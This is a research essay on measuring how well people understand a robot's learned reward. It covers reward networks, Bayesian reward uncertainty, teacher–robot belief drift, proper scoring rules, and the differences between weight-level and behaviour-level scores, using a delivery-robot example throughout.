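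Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) give an early example of such a test in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a network to predict the reward in a gridworld where an agent gets 1 for covering a goal square and 0 otherwise. A saliency map, which shows how strongly the output responds to each pixel, suggested that the network was using an unexpected rule, so they constructed scenes to identify it. The network predicted almost 1 when there was no goal on the map and almost 0 when there were two, even though the agent had just reached one of them. It had learned to predict 1 whenever no goal was visible, which happened in training only when the agent was covering the goal.

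A change in the network's output does not always change behaviour. When Michaud and colleagues put two goals in the environment, the network's outputs were very different from the true rewards, yet agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Shaping can cause the opposite problem, where editing a single metre does not reveal the penalty for mud. The researcher should therefore measure the edit's effect on complete trips with the same start.

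The effect may also depend on the situation. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a kitchen robot whose distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. Similarly, the delivery robot's network might penalise mud by 3 per metre when the robot carries a parcel and by 0 when it doesn't. If the robot carried a parcel on half of its trips, the average effect would be 1.5 per metre, which is wrong for every trip. The researcher should therefore ask what the robot would do about mud when carrying a parcel, and use only those trips for the reference.

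### Leaving out the features

If no set of concepts describes the network well, the researcher can score preferences or behaviour alone, since neither score uses the robot's weights.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) scored understanding directly against a network's outputs. Each explanation showed part of a trajectory, an alternative from the same starting state, and the average reward of each. The learner was another neural network, which stood in for a person and received 46 hand-made features of each trajectory. After 800 explanations, its predictions for new trajectories correlated with the real rewards at 0.60 at most. The researchers suggest that the features may have lost information, that there were too few examples, or that the reward was too noisy to learn. They didn't test any people, so 0.60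 is not an estimate of how well a person would do.

Noise is a problem for any test of this kind. Wehner and colleagues found that their learned reward often gave different values to situations that looked alike. This is another reason to require a minimum difference between the returns in each pair.

Scoring behaviour is also difficult because it requires a policy. Jenner and Gleave point out that training one can take a lot of computation, and that if it performs badly, either the reward or the training could be at fault. A preference test needs only the network, but it can miss what the robot will do when it is trained to maximise the reward. One of Tien and colleagues' networks correctly scored a robot arm that reached its target above one that folded up. When they trained the arm on this reward, it folded up and spun very fast, which scored higher than reaching the target. A person could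 answer every question about reaching and folding correctly without expecting the spinning. The test therefore needs to include trajectories from a robot trained on the network.

### Using the reward the network was trained on

In simulation, researchers often write a reward themselves, use it to label trajectories, and train the network on those labels. The network may learn something other than this intended reward. Scoring people's beliefs against the written reward is therefore unreliable, even though its named features and exact weights make the comparison easy.

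Tien and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks. They used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories, trained a network on the labels, and trained robots on either the network or the true reward.

| Task | Network's accuracy on new pairs | Success of robots trained on the true reward | Success of robots trained on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 83% | 10% |
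| Feeding a person | 98% | 99% | 60% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 97% | 1% |

In every task, the network gave a higher return to the robot trained on it than to the successful one, so the robots had not simply failed to learn. Tien and colleagues attribute this to causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the right answer in training but isn't the reason for it. In most of the feeding data, the spoon approached from in front of the face, and the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of a smaller distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head. An observer who said that the robot was rewarded for this would be right, but would be marked wrong if the written reward were the reference.

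A reward network can also lack the information it needs. In another feeding experiment, hiding the food from the reward network cut the robot's success from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. If the written reward were the reference, the belief "it cares about spilling" would still be correct.

Comparing the network with the written reward before the test helps only if the comparison covers the right trajectories. Tien and colleagues trained some networks on labels with simulated human errors and measured their EPIC distance from the true reward. These networks were closer to the true reward than networks trained on perfect labels when the distance was measured on transitions from the training data, but further away when it was measured on transitions from the robots' later learning.

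Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found the same failure with camera images in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. They trained networks to prefer a simulated robot that picked up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. The networks preferred the correct trajectory in 83% of new pairs with the same colours, but in only 17% after the researchers swapped the colours. A person who assumed that the networks preferred the red cube would have predicted their choices correctly 83% of the time in both tests.

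Hwang and colleagues then gave the network a reason with each label, such as "the cube is larger", and trained it to base its preference on the part of its representation that matched the reason. Accuracy after the colour swap rose to 71% when the network learned two tasks together and to 96% when it learned four. The written reward would still have been a poor reference for the network trained on two tasks. The reasons came from a program, so people's own explanations may help less.

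Language reward models have similar problems. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes a way to make reward models insensitive to features such as answer length, which can affect the score without making the answer better. That is a sensible aim for training, but a test of beliefs about the reward has to count length as part of the reward as long as the network responds to it.

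In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000 words and word fragments. Although the models had similar training, their rankings differed substantially, even between models from the same developer, so knowing what a network was trained for is not enough to know what it rewards. A robotics researcher can similarly check the learned reward for every transition in a small gridworld, but an arm that moves continuously has infinitely many transitions, so any check has to use a sample.

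In the delivery example, the charging stations might have been only on dry roads during training. The teacher's labels would then have favoured trips with recharge stops, and the network could have learned a bonus for recharging that nobody intended. Scoring answers against the written reward, (−1, −3, 0), would give the teacher full marks and mark Ana down, just as scoring against the two-concept surrogate did. To catch this, the researcher can run the network on every question in the test and drop or correct those where its answer differs from the written reward's. If the study doesn't need a learned network, the robot can plan with the written reward, which makes the reference correct by construction.

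## What is the reference when the robot is itself uncertain?

A reward network can be hard to interpret, but it still gives one return for each trajectory. Many robots instead assign probabilities to several possible rewards. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* because demonstrations usually contain too little information to identify one reward. The robot starts with a prior distribution over rewards and updates it as evidence arrives. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for example, a robot forms its first distribution from demonstrations, then asks for comparisons about the features the demonstrations left unclear.

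A person can now be wrong about which rewards the robot considers likely, and also about how sure it is.

### The most probable reward, the mean and the whole distribution

Suppose the delivery robot considers two lists of weights equally likely. One is mud-tolerant and gives recharging a high weight, and the other is mud-averse and gives recharging no weight.

| Weights for metres, mud and recharge stops | Route A | Route B | Route C | Best route |
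|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud-tolerant (−1, 0, +4) | −10 | −6 | −7 | B |
| Mud-averse (−1, −6, 0) | −10 | −18 | −11 | A |
| Mean (−1, −3, +2) | −10 | −12 | −9 | C |

The mean is the list of weights that the robot had in earlier sections, but this robot is certain that those weights are wrong. Someone who says the robot would drive three extra metres to avoid a metre of mud describes neither possibility, since it would drive zero extra metres under one reward and six under the other. Route C is not the best route under either reward.

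The mean is still the right reference for predicting a robot that minimises its expected loss, where loss is how far a route falls short of the best one. Route C falls short by 1 whichever reward is correct, while A could fall short by 4 and B by 8. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a policy that is optimal for the mean reward always minimises this loss in expectation. A robot that minimises expected loss takes route C, and an observer who knows only the mean predicts its trip correctly.

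Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for the most probable reward instead. They object that the mean also averages over rewards that contradict the demonstrations. In their example, an expert moves along a row of five states and chooses the same action in all of them. With a uniform prior, the mean reward makes a different action optimal in two states, while the most probable reward makes the expert's action optimal in all five. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about average loss, not agreement with the expert.

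The most probable reward also has problems as a reference. Ramachandran and Amir point out that it is less representative than the mean when the distribution has several peaks. If the delivery robot gave the mud-tolerant reward a probability of 51%, using the most probable reward as the reference would ignore the other 49%.

When a researcher scores predictions of the next trip, the reference is the route the robot's planner chooses. The researcher doesn't have to settle the dispute, but does need to know whether the planner uses the mean reward, the most probable reward or something else.

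A teacher needs to know the robot's whole distribution over reward weights. The uncertain robot and a robot that is sure of the mean weights both take route C. But if the teacher says that B is better than A, the uncertain robot can rule out the mud-averse reward and take route B from then on, while the sure robot has no other reward to switch to. A teacher who knows only the mean can't tell which robot would benefit from the lesson.

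A full distribution over many weights is hard to describe, so Habibian and colleagues summarise it by the behaviour it leads to. They find the best trajectory for each possible reward, then take the mean and standard deviation of each feature across those trajectories. For the uncertain delivery robot, the best routes are A and B. Travel has a mean of 8 metres and a standard deviation of 2, mud has a mean of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 1, and recharge stops have a mean and standard deviation of zero. The summary implies that the robot will certainly not recharge, but if the robot plans with the mean reward, it takes route C and recharges. The summary describes a robot that picks one of its possible rewards at random and acts on it, so the summary is a suitable reference only for a robot that behaves that way.

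### The belief at a stated moment

The reference also changes with every lesson, though the robot does not always learn straight away. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, distinguish robots that never update during a study, update once after a session, update after each episode or update continuously. They recommend tracing exactly when the robot's model changes and comparing that with when the teacher first sees a sign of learning.

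What a robot appears to have learned can differ greatly from what it has actually learned. Dallas and colleagues reviewed 20 studies, including some in which the robot did not learn at all. Scripted gaze and movements still gave the impression that it was adapting, and teachers changed their demonstrations in response.

Suppose a teacher corrects the delivery robot on Monday morning, but the robot only updates overnight. If the teacher thinks that afternoon that the robot has ruled out the mud-averse reward, the teacher is wrong, because the robot won't rule it out until it updates. The researcher should therefore save a copy of the robot's distribution each time participants answer a question, and score each answer against that copy.

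### Drift between the robot's belief and the teacher's model

Mirenzi and Admoni use the whole distribution as the reference. They first scale every list of weights to a length of 1, which also fixes a problem with the mean. Without this step, multiplying the mud-averse weights by four would change the best route under the mean from C to A, even though the robot would make the same choices under those weights. With a fixed length, rescaling one possibility can't change the mean, but the result still depends on the units of the features, as it does with cosine scores.

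Each possible list of weights is then a point on a sphere, or on a circle if there are only two features. As before, a preference for trajectory A over trajectory B favours the weights that give A at least as high a return as B. These weights fill the half of the sphere within 90° of the direction f(A) − f(B), and Mirenzi and Admoni call the preference a half-space constraint. In the mathematical analysis, the robot discards the other half and treats all the remaining weights as equally likely, so no single reward is the most probable.

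Mirenzi and Admoni measure how well the robot has learned by the average cosine between its possible weights and the true ones. They chose this over the cosine of the mean direction because the mean can be correct while the robot is still very uncertain. With two features, for example, a single comparison can leave a half-circle of possible weights centred on the true direction. The mean direction then has a cosine of 1, although some of the remaining weights are almost 90° away from the true direction. The average cosine is 2/π, or about 0.64.

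The teacher has a model of the robot's belief, and this model goes out of date when someone else teaches the robot. If the teacher's model includes every list of weights that the robot still considers possible, the drift is

D = log₂(size of the region in the teacher's model / size of the region in the robot's belief).

Drift equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. One bit of drift means the robot has narrowed its possibilities to half of those the teacher thinks remain.

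In Mirenzi and Admoni's two-dimensional example, one teacher's comparison removes three quarters of the robot's possible weights, and a second teacher misses the lesson. The reduction corresponds to going from 180° of the circle to the 45° between 0° and 45°. The second teacher still thinks anything from 0° to 180° is possible, so the drift is log₂(180/45) = 2 bits. That teacher might choose a comparison that rules out everything above 90°, expecting it to halve the possibilities, but the robot has already ruled those weights out and learns nothing.

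The robot can correct the teacher with an understanding statement, a pair of trajectories marked to show which one the robot prefers. The teacher treats this statement as a half-space constraint on the robot's belief. Mirenzi and Admoni compare two ways of choosing it.

A mean statement points in the robot's mean direction, 22.5°, and the teacher learns from it that the robot's weights are within 90° of that direction. The teacher can then rule out everything above 112.5°, which removes log₂(180/112.5) = 0.68 bits of the teacher's error. A corrective statement, also called a ToM-2 statement, is the one that removes most of the teacher's error while remaining true of the robot's belief. Here it points to −45°, so the teacher can rule out everything above 45°, which removes all 2 bits.

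The robot's weights can't be at −45°, so a person who took the corrective statement as a description of the robot's reward would be misled. The statement works only if the teacher uses it to rule out possibilities.

### Why the simulations use earth mover's distance

The calculation in bits is exact only if each comparison completely eliminates the weights that contradict it. In the simulations, the robot only lowers the probability of those weights, so Mirenzi and Admoni instead measure drift by earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They measure distance along the surface of the sphere.

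It compares whole distributions, so it would distinguish the robot undecided between two rewards from the one sure of their mean. It also accounts for how far apart the weights are, which the calculation in bits leaves out. In the two-dimensional example, the distance between the teacher's model and the robot's belief is 67.5° at first, 33.75° after the mean statement and zero after the corrective one. The mean statement removes half of the drift by this measure but only about a third in bits.

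The simulations had 10 to 30 features and four teachers who took turns of two rounds each. Each teacher knew the true reward but updated their model of the robot only from their own lessons and any statement they received at the start of a turn. Mirenzi and Admoni ran 50 trials and counted the rounds until the average cosine reached 0.8.

| Teaching method | Rounds needed per feature |
|---|---|
| The robot chooses its own questions | 1.6 |
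| Teachers with no statements | 1.1 |
| Teachers with corrective statements | 0.95 |
| Teachers whose models are always up to date | 0.8 |

Corrective statements therefore recovered about half of what the teachers lost through drift. Mean statements helped with 10 features, but with 20 or more they were no better than silence and sometimes worse. A mean statement rules out only weights more than 90° from the robot's mean, and a teacher whose model is already fairly narrow has few such weights left to rule out.

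### The study with 101 people

Mirenzi and Admoni then asked people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. The reward had nine weights, three for each object. Participants saw the correct arrangement and took turns with a simulated co-teacher, whose lessons they could not see. Each participant taught eight of the 16 rounds in each of three conditions: no statements, mean statements and corrective statements.

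The robot's final average cosine was 0.30 standardised units higher with corrective statements than with none (p = 0.006), and 0.24 units higher than with mean statements (p = 0.018). A standardised unit is the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two results. If those differences are normally distributed, about 62% of people would do better with corrective statements than with none, and about 59% would do better than with mean statements.

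Mirenzi and Admoni added up how much the robot's regret fell during the participants' rounds, to separate the participants' contribution from the co-teacher's. Regret fell 0.24 units more with corrective statements than with no statements (p = 0.038), but only 0.07 units more than with mean statements, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.48).

The study did not measure drift in people's beliefs. The robot chose its corrective statements using a model of each participant, which assumed that people learn from their own lessons exactly as the robot does and take in every statement fully. This model was correct by design in the simulations, but nobody checked it against the participants. Participants completed the sentence "The robot believes ..." after each statement, and after each turn they rated how much the robot had learned about each object, but the published results cover only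 the average cosine and regret. Those results show that corrective statements can improve teaching, but they do not show that drift measures what a person believes.

### Modelled and measured beliefs

Corrective statements come from earlier work on robots that model what their teacher thinks they know. In *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025) proposed a robot that learns a card-sorting rule and estimates how rationally the teacher interprets its feedback. It would start each statement with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if", so that the teacher would not mistake a guess for a settled belief. The paper described planned experiments but reported no results.

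In a 2026 study, Callaghan and colleagues built such an agent and added two common biases to its models of the teacher. One model describes teachers who keep placing cards that resemble the rule and forget to rule out alternatives. When the agent detected a probable misunderstanding, it named the rule the teacher seemed to be teaching and an alternative it had not yet ruled out. For example, it might tell a teacher who was sorting cards by shape that the rule could still be about fill.

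With simulated teachers, the agent ended up giving the correct teacher model a probability of at least 0.9. There was no correct model to compare with for the 30 human teachers. Their more informative lessons suggest that the agent's estimates were useful, though not necessarily accurate.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* combines modelled and measured beliefs. Its program represents a person's belief as many possible lists of weights. After a demonstration, it narrows these to the ones the person should have inferred, and after a test, to the ones that fit the person's answer. Only the second step uses evidence about the person, so a researcher who wants to report a measured belief should leave out the first.

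Habibian and colleagues measured people's beliefs directly. Their robot chose questions to reveal what it had learned, on the assumption that people expect the options in a question to differ only in what the robot is unsure about. For example, if both options stack the dishes but carry them at different heights, the robot seems to know about stacking but not height. In an online study, 50 people watched sets of three questions and rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot understood each of three preferences. They correctly rated the robot as less sure of the preferences it had not learned, whether there were one or two of them.

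The ratings show that people could tell which preferences the robot was surer about, but not whether they knew how sure it was, because nobody had defined what probability a rating of 4 stands for. The phrase "I think" doesn't stand for a defined probability either. To compare a person's answer with the robot's distribution, the researcher has to ask for probabilities.

### Scoring a stated probability

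Some scoring formulas give people a reason to exaggerate. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a forecaster believes the chance of sun is 70%, cloud 20% and rain 10%, and is paid the probability they report for whatever happens. An honest forecast earns 0.54 on average, but claiming to be certain of sun would earn 0.70. The confidence ratings that Huang and colleagues used to score predictions of a car's driving encourage exaggeration in a similar way.

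A scoring rule is proper if people expect to do best by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if they expect to do worse with any other answer. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) reviews many such rules. One is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, counting what happened as 1 and everything else as 0. Lower is better in this form. The weather forecaster's expected penalty is 0.46 for answering honestly and 0.60 for claiming to be certain of sun. Another is the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

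To use these rules, the researcher can tell the observers that a computer will draw one of the delivery robot's two possible rewards, using the robot's own probabilities. The researcher then asks how likely the computer is to draw the mud-tolerant reward. Because the researcher knows that the robot gives this reward a 50% probability, they can calculate the expected penalty for each answer exactly without making the draw. Suppose Ana answers 50%, Ben 80% and Cara 100%. The table shows how much each expected penalty exceeds the lowest possible one.

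| | Answer | Excess Brier penalty | Excess logarithmic penalty, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 80% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Cara | 100% | 0.50 | Infinite |

Ben's Brier penalty is 0.08 if the computer draws the mud-tolerant reward and 1.28 if it draws the other, for an average of 0.68. Ana's penalty is 0.50 either way, so Ben's average is 0.18 higher.

The excess logarithmic penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same quantity as Mirenzi and Admoni's drift. A researcher could therefore measure drift in bits from people's answers instead of estimating it from a model. Cara's infinite penalty comes from ruling out something to which the robot still assigns some probability. Mirenzi and Admoni's calculation assumes that a teacher never does this, but people do sometimes answer 0% or 100%, so the Brier score is often more practical.

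The scoring rule also determines which reference the researcher is really using. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a zero-one score, which checks only whether the most probable answer was correct. If the robot gave the mud-tolerant reward 60%, answers of 51% and 100% would get the same score. Another rule uses the squared distance between the mean of the person's answer and the outcome. It is proper but not strictly proper, because someone who is certain of the weights (−1, −3, +2) scores as well as someone who knows that the robot has split its probability between the two possibilities. The Brier and logarithmic scores reward knowing the whole distribution.

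Reporting a distribution over many weights at once would be too much for most people. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of methods for drawing out what experts believe, notes that reporting even one full probability distribution is challenging. The researcher can instead ask for the probability of one statement at a time, such as "B is better than A", and score each answer separately. The answers cover only the statements in the test, so the researcher should choose statements that matter for the next trip or lesson.

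An answer of 50% can also mean two different things. Ana may be sure the robot is undecided, or she may think it has settled on one of the rewards but not know which. Under a proper score, 50% is her best answer in both cases, but only the first belief is correct. A second question can separate them: "How likely is it that the robot is at least 90% sure of one of these rewards?" Ana will answer 0% if she knows the robot is undecided. If she thinks it has settled on a reward, she will answer 100% and receive the largest possible Brier penalty.

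## How much does the choice of level change measured accuracy?

Ana's estimates of the delivery robot's weights are all twice the real values, Ben's penalty for mud is about half the real one, and Cara's value for recharging is three times the real one. The table compares their beliefs with the robot's reward in eight ways. The ranking score is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and regret is calculated for the route each observer predicts. Route D is the dry 14-metre route with a recharge stop.

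| Measure | Ana | Ben | Cara | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the weights | 3.74 | 1.61 | 4.03 | Ben, Ana, Cara |
| Cosine between the weights | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | Ana, Ben, Cara |
| Ranking of A, B and C | 1 | −0.33 | 1 | Ana and Cara, Ben |
| Regret when choosing among A, B and C | 0 | 3 | 0 | Ana and Cara, Ben |
| Ranking of A and D | 1 | 1 | −1 | Ana and Ben, Cara |
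| Regret when choosing between A and D | 0 | 0 | 2 | Ana and Ben, Cara |
| Ranking of all four routes | 1 | 0.18 | 0.55 | Ana, Cara, Ben |
| Regret when choosing among all four | 0 | 3 | 0 | Ana and Cara, Ben |

Ana overtakes Ben in the second row because her doubling does not affect the cosine. Cara overtakes him in the third because his penalty for mud is so light that the muddy route B looks best, while her error about recharging does not change the order of these routes. Ben moves ahead of her again on A and D, which have no mud, because her error about recharging does change their order. With all four routes, Cara leads because she gets one pair wrong and he gets two.

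The ranking and the regret never put Ben and Cara in opposite orders on the same set of routes. Changing the routes reversed their order at both levels, so here the choice of routes matters as much as the choice of level. Whether Ben or Cara predicts the robot better overall depends on where the robot works. Ben's average regret is lower than Cara's if the robot chooses between routes like A and D on more than 60% of its trips, and among routes like A, B and C on the rest.

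### How far the levels diverge without human error

The three observers are invented, but Wilde and Alonso-Mora measured something close to the frequency of such reversals in simulation. They drew 100 random lists of weights, treated one as correct and the others as estimates of it, and had a planner find the best trajectory for each. Then they correlated each estimate's cosine with its relative reward, which is the reward its trajectory earned as a share of the best available. Across 1,000 combinations of correct weights and environment, the average correlation was 0.41 for a mobile robot and 0.45 for both a simulated car and an arm that served drinks. Individual correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.96.

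No person took part, so planning mistakes and careless answers did not affect these numbers. Weight similarity and reward diverge because of how a planner turns weights into trajectories. Many different weights lead to the same path around an obstacle, until a small further change sends the robot around the other side. In some environments, most estimates with a cosine above 0.5 led to nearly the best reward, while in others, estimates with a cosine of about 0.95 led to a normalised reward below 0.25. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that a cosine below 1, however close, does not limit how much reward can be lost.

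A correlation of 0.4 between people's weight scores and their behaviour scores may therefore not be evidence of anything about people. The simulated figures may not apply to a real study, because the beliefs of participants who have all seen the same robot are probably more alike than random weights are. But researchers can calculate a baseline for their own study by giving each participant's stated weights to the planner and scoring the routes it returns. The correlation between those scores and the cosines is the one to expect from people who plan perfectly.

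### Two components in people's scores

Sanneman examined how such scores correlate by giving participants four tests of how well their idea of a reward matched an agent's, and then running a factor analysis. This method looks for a smaller number of underlying components that could account for the correlations between scores across participants. A score's loading shows how strongly it is related to a component.

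The analysis found two components. Feature alignment is how similar a person's features and weights are to the agent's, and policy alignment is how similar the resulting behaviour is. The tests of behaviour had weaker loadings, which Sanneman and colleagues think is probably because turning a reward into a policy adds difficulty. Noisier scores would also have weaker loadings.

Two components do not mean that the levels are unrelated. Suppose there are two weight scores and two behaviour scores. Scores at the same level have a correlation of r, and scores at different levels have a correlation of q. The two components then have sizes, called eigenvalues, of

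1 + r + 2q and 1 + r − 2q,

out of a total of 4. A common rule keeps a component if its eigenvalue is above 1, meaning that it accounts for more variation than a single score does. The second component passes whenever q is less than half of r. If r is 0.8, the rule finds two components when the levels are unrelated, and it also finds two when q is 0.39. In the latter case, the first component alone accounts for 65% of the variation, and all four scores contribute to it equally. The correlations in Wilde and Alonso-Mora's simulations would also produce two components if scores at the same level correlated above 0.9, with no human difference between knowing weights and predicting behaviour. The correlation between the levels is therefore more informative than the number of components.

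The components may also partly reflect the format of the questions. With four scores and two components, at least one component has two scores or fewer. People who find pictures of routes confusing would do badly on every test that uses them, and the analysis could group those tests together even if these people knew what the robot rewards. To separate format from level, a researcher could use pictures to ask about some weights and words to ask about some routes.

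### When an effect appears at only one level

In their experiments with simplified reward maps, Sanneman and colleagues tested the same people at both levels. Participants drew paths and ranked a set of features by importance. The feature score was the intersection over union of the pairwise comparisons alone, so participants got no credit for naming the right features. After exclusions, each of the two experiments had 45 people. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the error in the map.

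| Experiment | Feature ranking | Best path |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 |
| Grid, smoothly changing rewards | −0.97 | −0.63 |
| Colours, smoothly changing rewards | −0.47 | Not significant |
| Colours, rewards that jump | −0.40 | Not significant |

In the colour experiment, more accurate maps improved understanding as measured by feature rankings, but had no significant effect as measured by paths. The path test may have been too imprecise to detect an effect, which would weaken the evidence that the two measures disagree. When Sanneman and colleagues analysed both colour rewards together, the path score still fell as map error rose, with a slope of −1.11 (p = 0.12). That p-value implies a 95% interval from about −2.5 to 0.3, which includes the slope of −2.19 from the grid experiment, although the slopes are only roughly comparable because the rewards covered different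 ranges in the two experiments.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the weak result. Some people found the best path by luck even when their map was uninformative, and each person drew only one path per reward, so a lucky path counted in full. The colour map was also separate from the grid where people drew the path, which added a step between understanding the reward and using it.

The researchers compared each score with the maps but did not compare the two scores with each other. In the random grid, better maps improved both scores, which by itself would give them a correlation of about 0.83 × 0.68 = 0.56. That would be true even if, among people with equally good maps, those who ranked the features well drew no better paths than the rest. Finding out whether the same people do well at both levels requires comparing people who received the same explanation.

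The type of explanation may matter too. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* compared many types for simple rewards, which have few features, and complex rewards, which have many. Showing people the reward directly was effective for both. Abstractions, which combine features into broader ones, supported understanding better than every other type except showing the reward directly. For complex rewards, abstractions were also associated with a lower workload, and full or nearly full information with a higher one.

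Sanneman and Shah predicted in 2021 that explanations based on behaviour, such as demonstrations, would work better than those based on features when rewards were complex. Direct information and abstractions are both based on features, so the results go against this prediction. However, the overall result combines several tests, so it does not show whether the same explanation would work best at each level. People who have just seen a list of weights can repeat it, which gives direct information an advantage on questions about weights, but they may still be unable to plan with it. If demonstrations worked best when people had to draw routes, the advice to show people the reward directly would hold for only one of the two references.

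### Better descriptions, worse predictions

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) scored both descriptions and predictions in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They recruited 124 people with no training in AI to study an agent that controls a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which of four objects the tank would attack, then saw what it did.

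One group saw nothing else. A second also saw reward bars, which showed how much of each of six kinds of reward the agent expected from each action. A third also saw saliency maps, which showed the parts of the scene that most affected those expectations. A fourth saw both. At the end, everyone wrote down how the agent made its decisions.

People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005), but their predictions were not consistently better. At three of the 14 decisions, they were the least accurate group, and the people with no explanation were the most accurate. At four others, at least 75% of the people with no explanation were right, which left little room for improvement. At two, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing.

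A researcher who scored only descriptions would recommend giving people both explanations, while one who scored predictions at those three decisions would advise against it. Anderson and colleagues found that the effects cancelled out across all decisions, so the reversal is limited to particular situations. They also compared groups, so their results don't show whether the people who wrote the best descriptions made worse predictions.

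Too much information may explain part of the gap. Getting both explanations slowed people at every decision by more than the sum of the delays from each explanation alone, and this group accounted for 63% of the timeouts. Some of these people may have understood the agent but been unable to apply what they knew in eight minutes.

The description and prediction scores also used different standards of correctness. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) list the four ideas that earned most of the marks for a description: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies instead of friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. The agent's designers wanted it to follow these principles, so the description score partly measured knowledge of the intended behaviour. The prediction score measured knowledge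 of the learned behaviour, because predictions had to match what the trained agent did.

At one of the three decisions where the group with no explanation did best, a participant predicted the target correctly "because it is the lowest health of all of the enemy objects". That reason is almost the opposite of the fourth principle. Someone who relied on it could gain marks for predicting and lose them for describing, though both answers came from the same belief. Two researchers who marked the same sample of descriptions agreed on 90.2% of the codes. This shows that they applied the scheme consistently, but not that the scheme was true of the trained agent.

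### Knowledge, skill or noise

Someone can do better at one level than another because they know different things about the weights and the behaviour, because they lack a skill such as planning or arithmetic, or because the scores are unreliable. A test's reliability is the correlation expected between two equivalent versions of it. If two tests have reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂, a researcher should expect to observe

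observed correlation = true correlation × √(ρ₁ρ₂).

Suppose a test of weights has a reliability of 0.8 and a single drawn path has a reliability of 0.3. Even if the underlying abilities were perfectly correlated, the scores would correlate at only √0.24 = 0.49. With six paths, the reliability of the path score rises to 6 × 0.3/(1 + 5 × 0.3) = 0.72, and the expected correlation rises to 0.76. An experiment with one path per person can therefore make the levels look much more separate than they are.

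To look for the other two causes, the researcher can ask each participant for weights and a route, then use a planner to find the best route for those weights. Comparing the participant's route and the planner's route with the robot's suggests where the mistake arose.

| Planner's route from the person's weights | Route the person draws | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The person planned badly or made a slip |
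| Wrong | The same wrong route | The person is mistaken about the weights |
| Wrong | Right | The person copied an earlier route, guessed, or stated weights they don't really use |

Ben belongs in the second row because the planner would choose route B given his weights, and he draws B too. Someone who states the robot's exact weights but draws route A belongs in the first row.

This comparison depends on people being able to express their beliefs as numbers, so it needs an experiment to support it. A random half of the participants would get the robot's exact weights, as in the control group for drawing routes, and the other half would infer them from demonstrations. A random half of each group would also get a calculator that adds up the return of any route from the weights they enter. Everyone would answer two equivalent sets of questions at each level.

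If people don't know the weights, giving them the exact weights should improve their routes even without the calculator, and the calculator should do little for people who had to infer them. Poor arithmetic would produce the opposite pattern. A calculator that only checks routes can't help someone who never thinks of the best one, so in a large environment it should also suggest routes. If the gap between levels is mostly noise, people's results on the two sets of questions at the same level should differ about as much as their results at different levels.

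The experiment also needs enough participants to estimate the correlation between levels precisely. With 45, an observed correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.62, which ranges from almost no relationship to a fairly strong one. With 200, the interval narrows to between 0.28 and 0.51.

### Adding the levels together

In 2021, Sanneman and Shah proposed combining their four tests into three composite scores. The feature score is the sum of the free-response and feature sub-selection scores, the policy score is the sum of the share of correct preferences and the best-demonstration score, and the overall score is the sum of all four. They weight the tests equally because all four scores are normalised.

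Normalised scores may still not be comparable. All three observers have the robot's features and the order of its weights right, so each gets 2 out of 2 on the feature score. On routes A, B and C, Ana and Cara get full marks on the policy score, for a total of 4. Ben gets only a third of the preferences right and predicts the worst route, yet his total is 3.67, because the original best-demonstration formula gives him 1.33 when the returns are negative. The later, range-based version lowers his total to 2.33. On routes A and D, the range-based version gives Ben a total of 4 and Cara a total of 2.

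Equal weights also don't give the tests equal influence. The feature tests supply half the marks here, but every observer scores the same on them, so the ranking depends only on the policy tests. In a real study, the test with the most widely spread scores usually has the most influence. Guessing further complicates the combined score, because an observer who guesses would get half the marks on pairs of trajectories but might get almost none for describing the features.

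The weighting of a composite score can also determine which explanation looks best. Suppose people who see the list of reward weights average 1.0 on questions about the weights and 0.6 on drawing routes, while people who see demonstrations average 0.6 and 0.8. If both tasks count equally, the list scores higher, with a total of 1.6 against 1.4. Demonstrations score higher once drawing routes counts for more than two-thirds of the composite. A researcher who reports a composite should also report this switching point, because readers may care more about one level than the researcher did.

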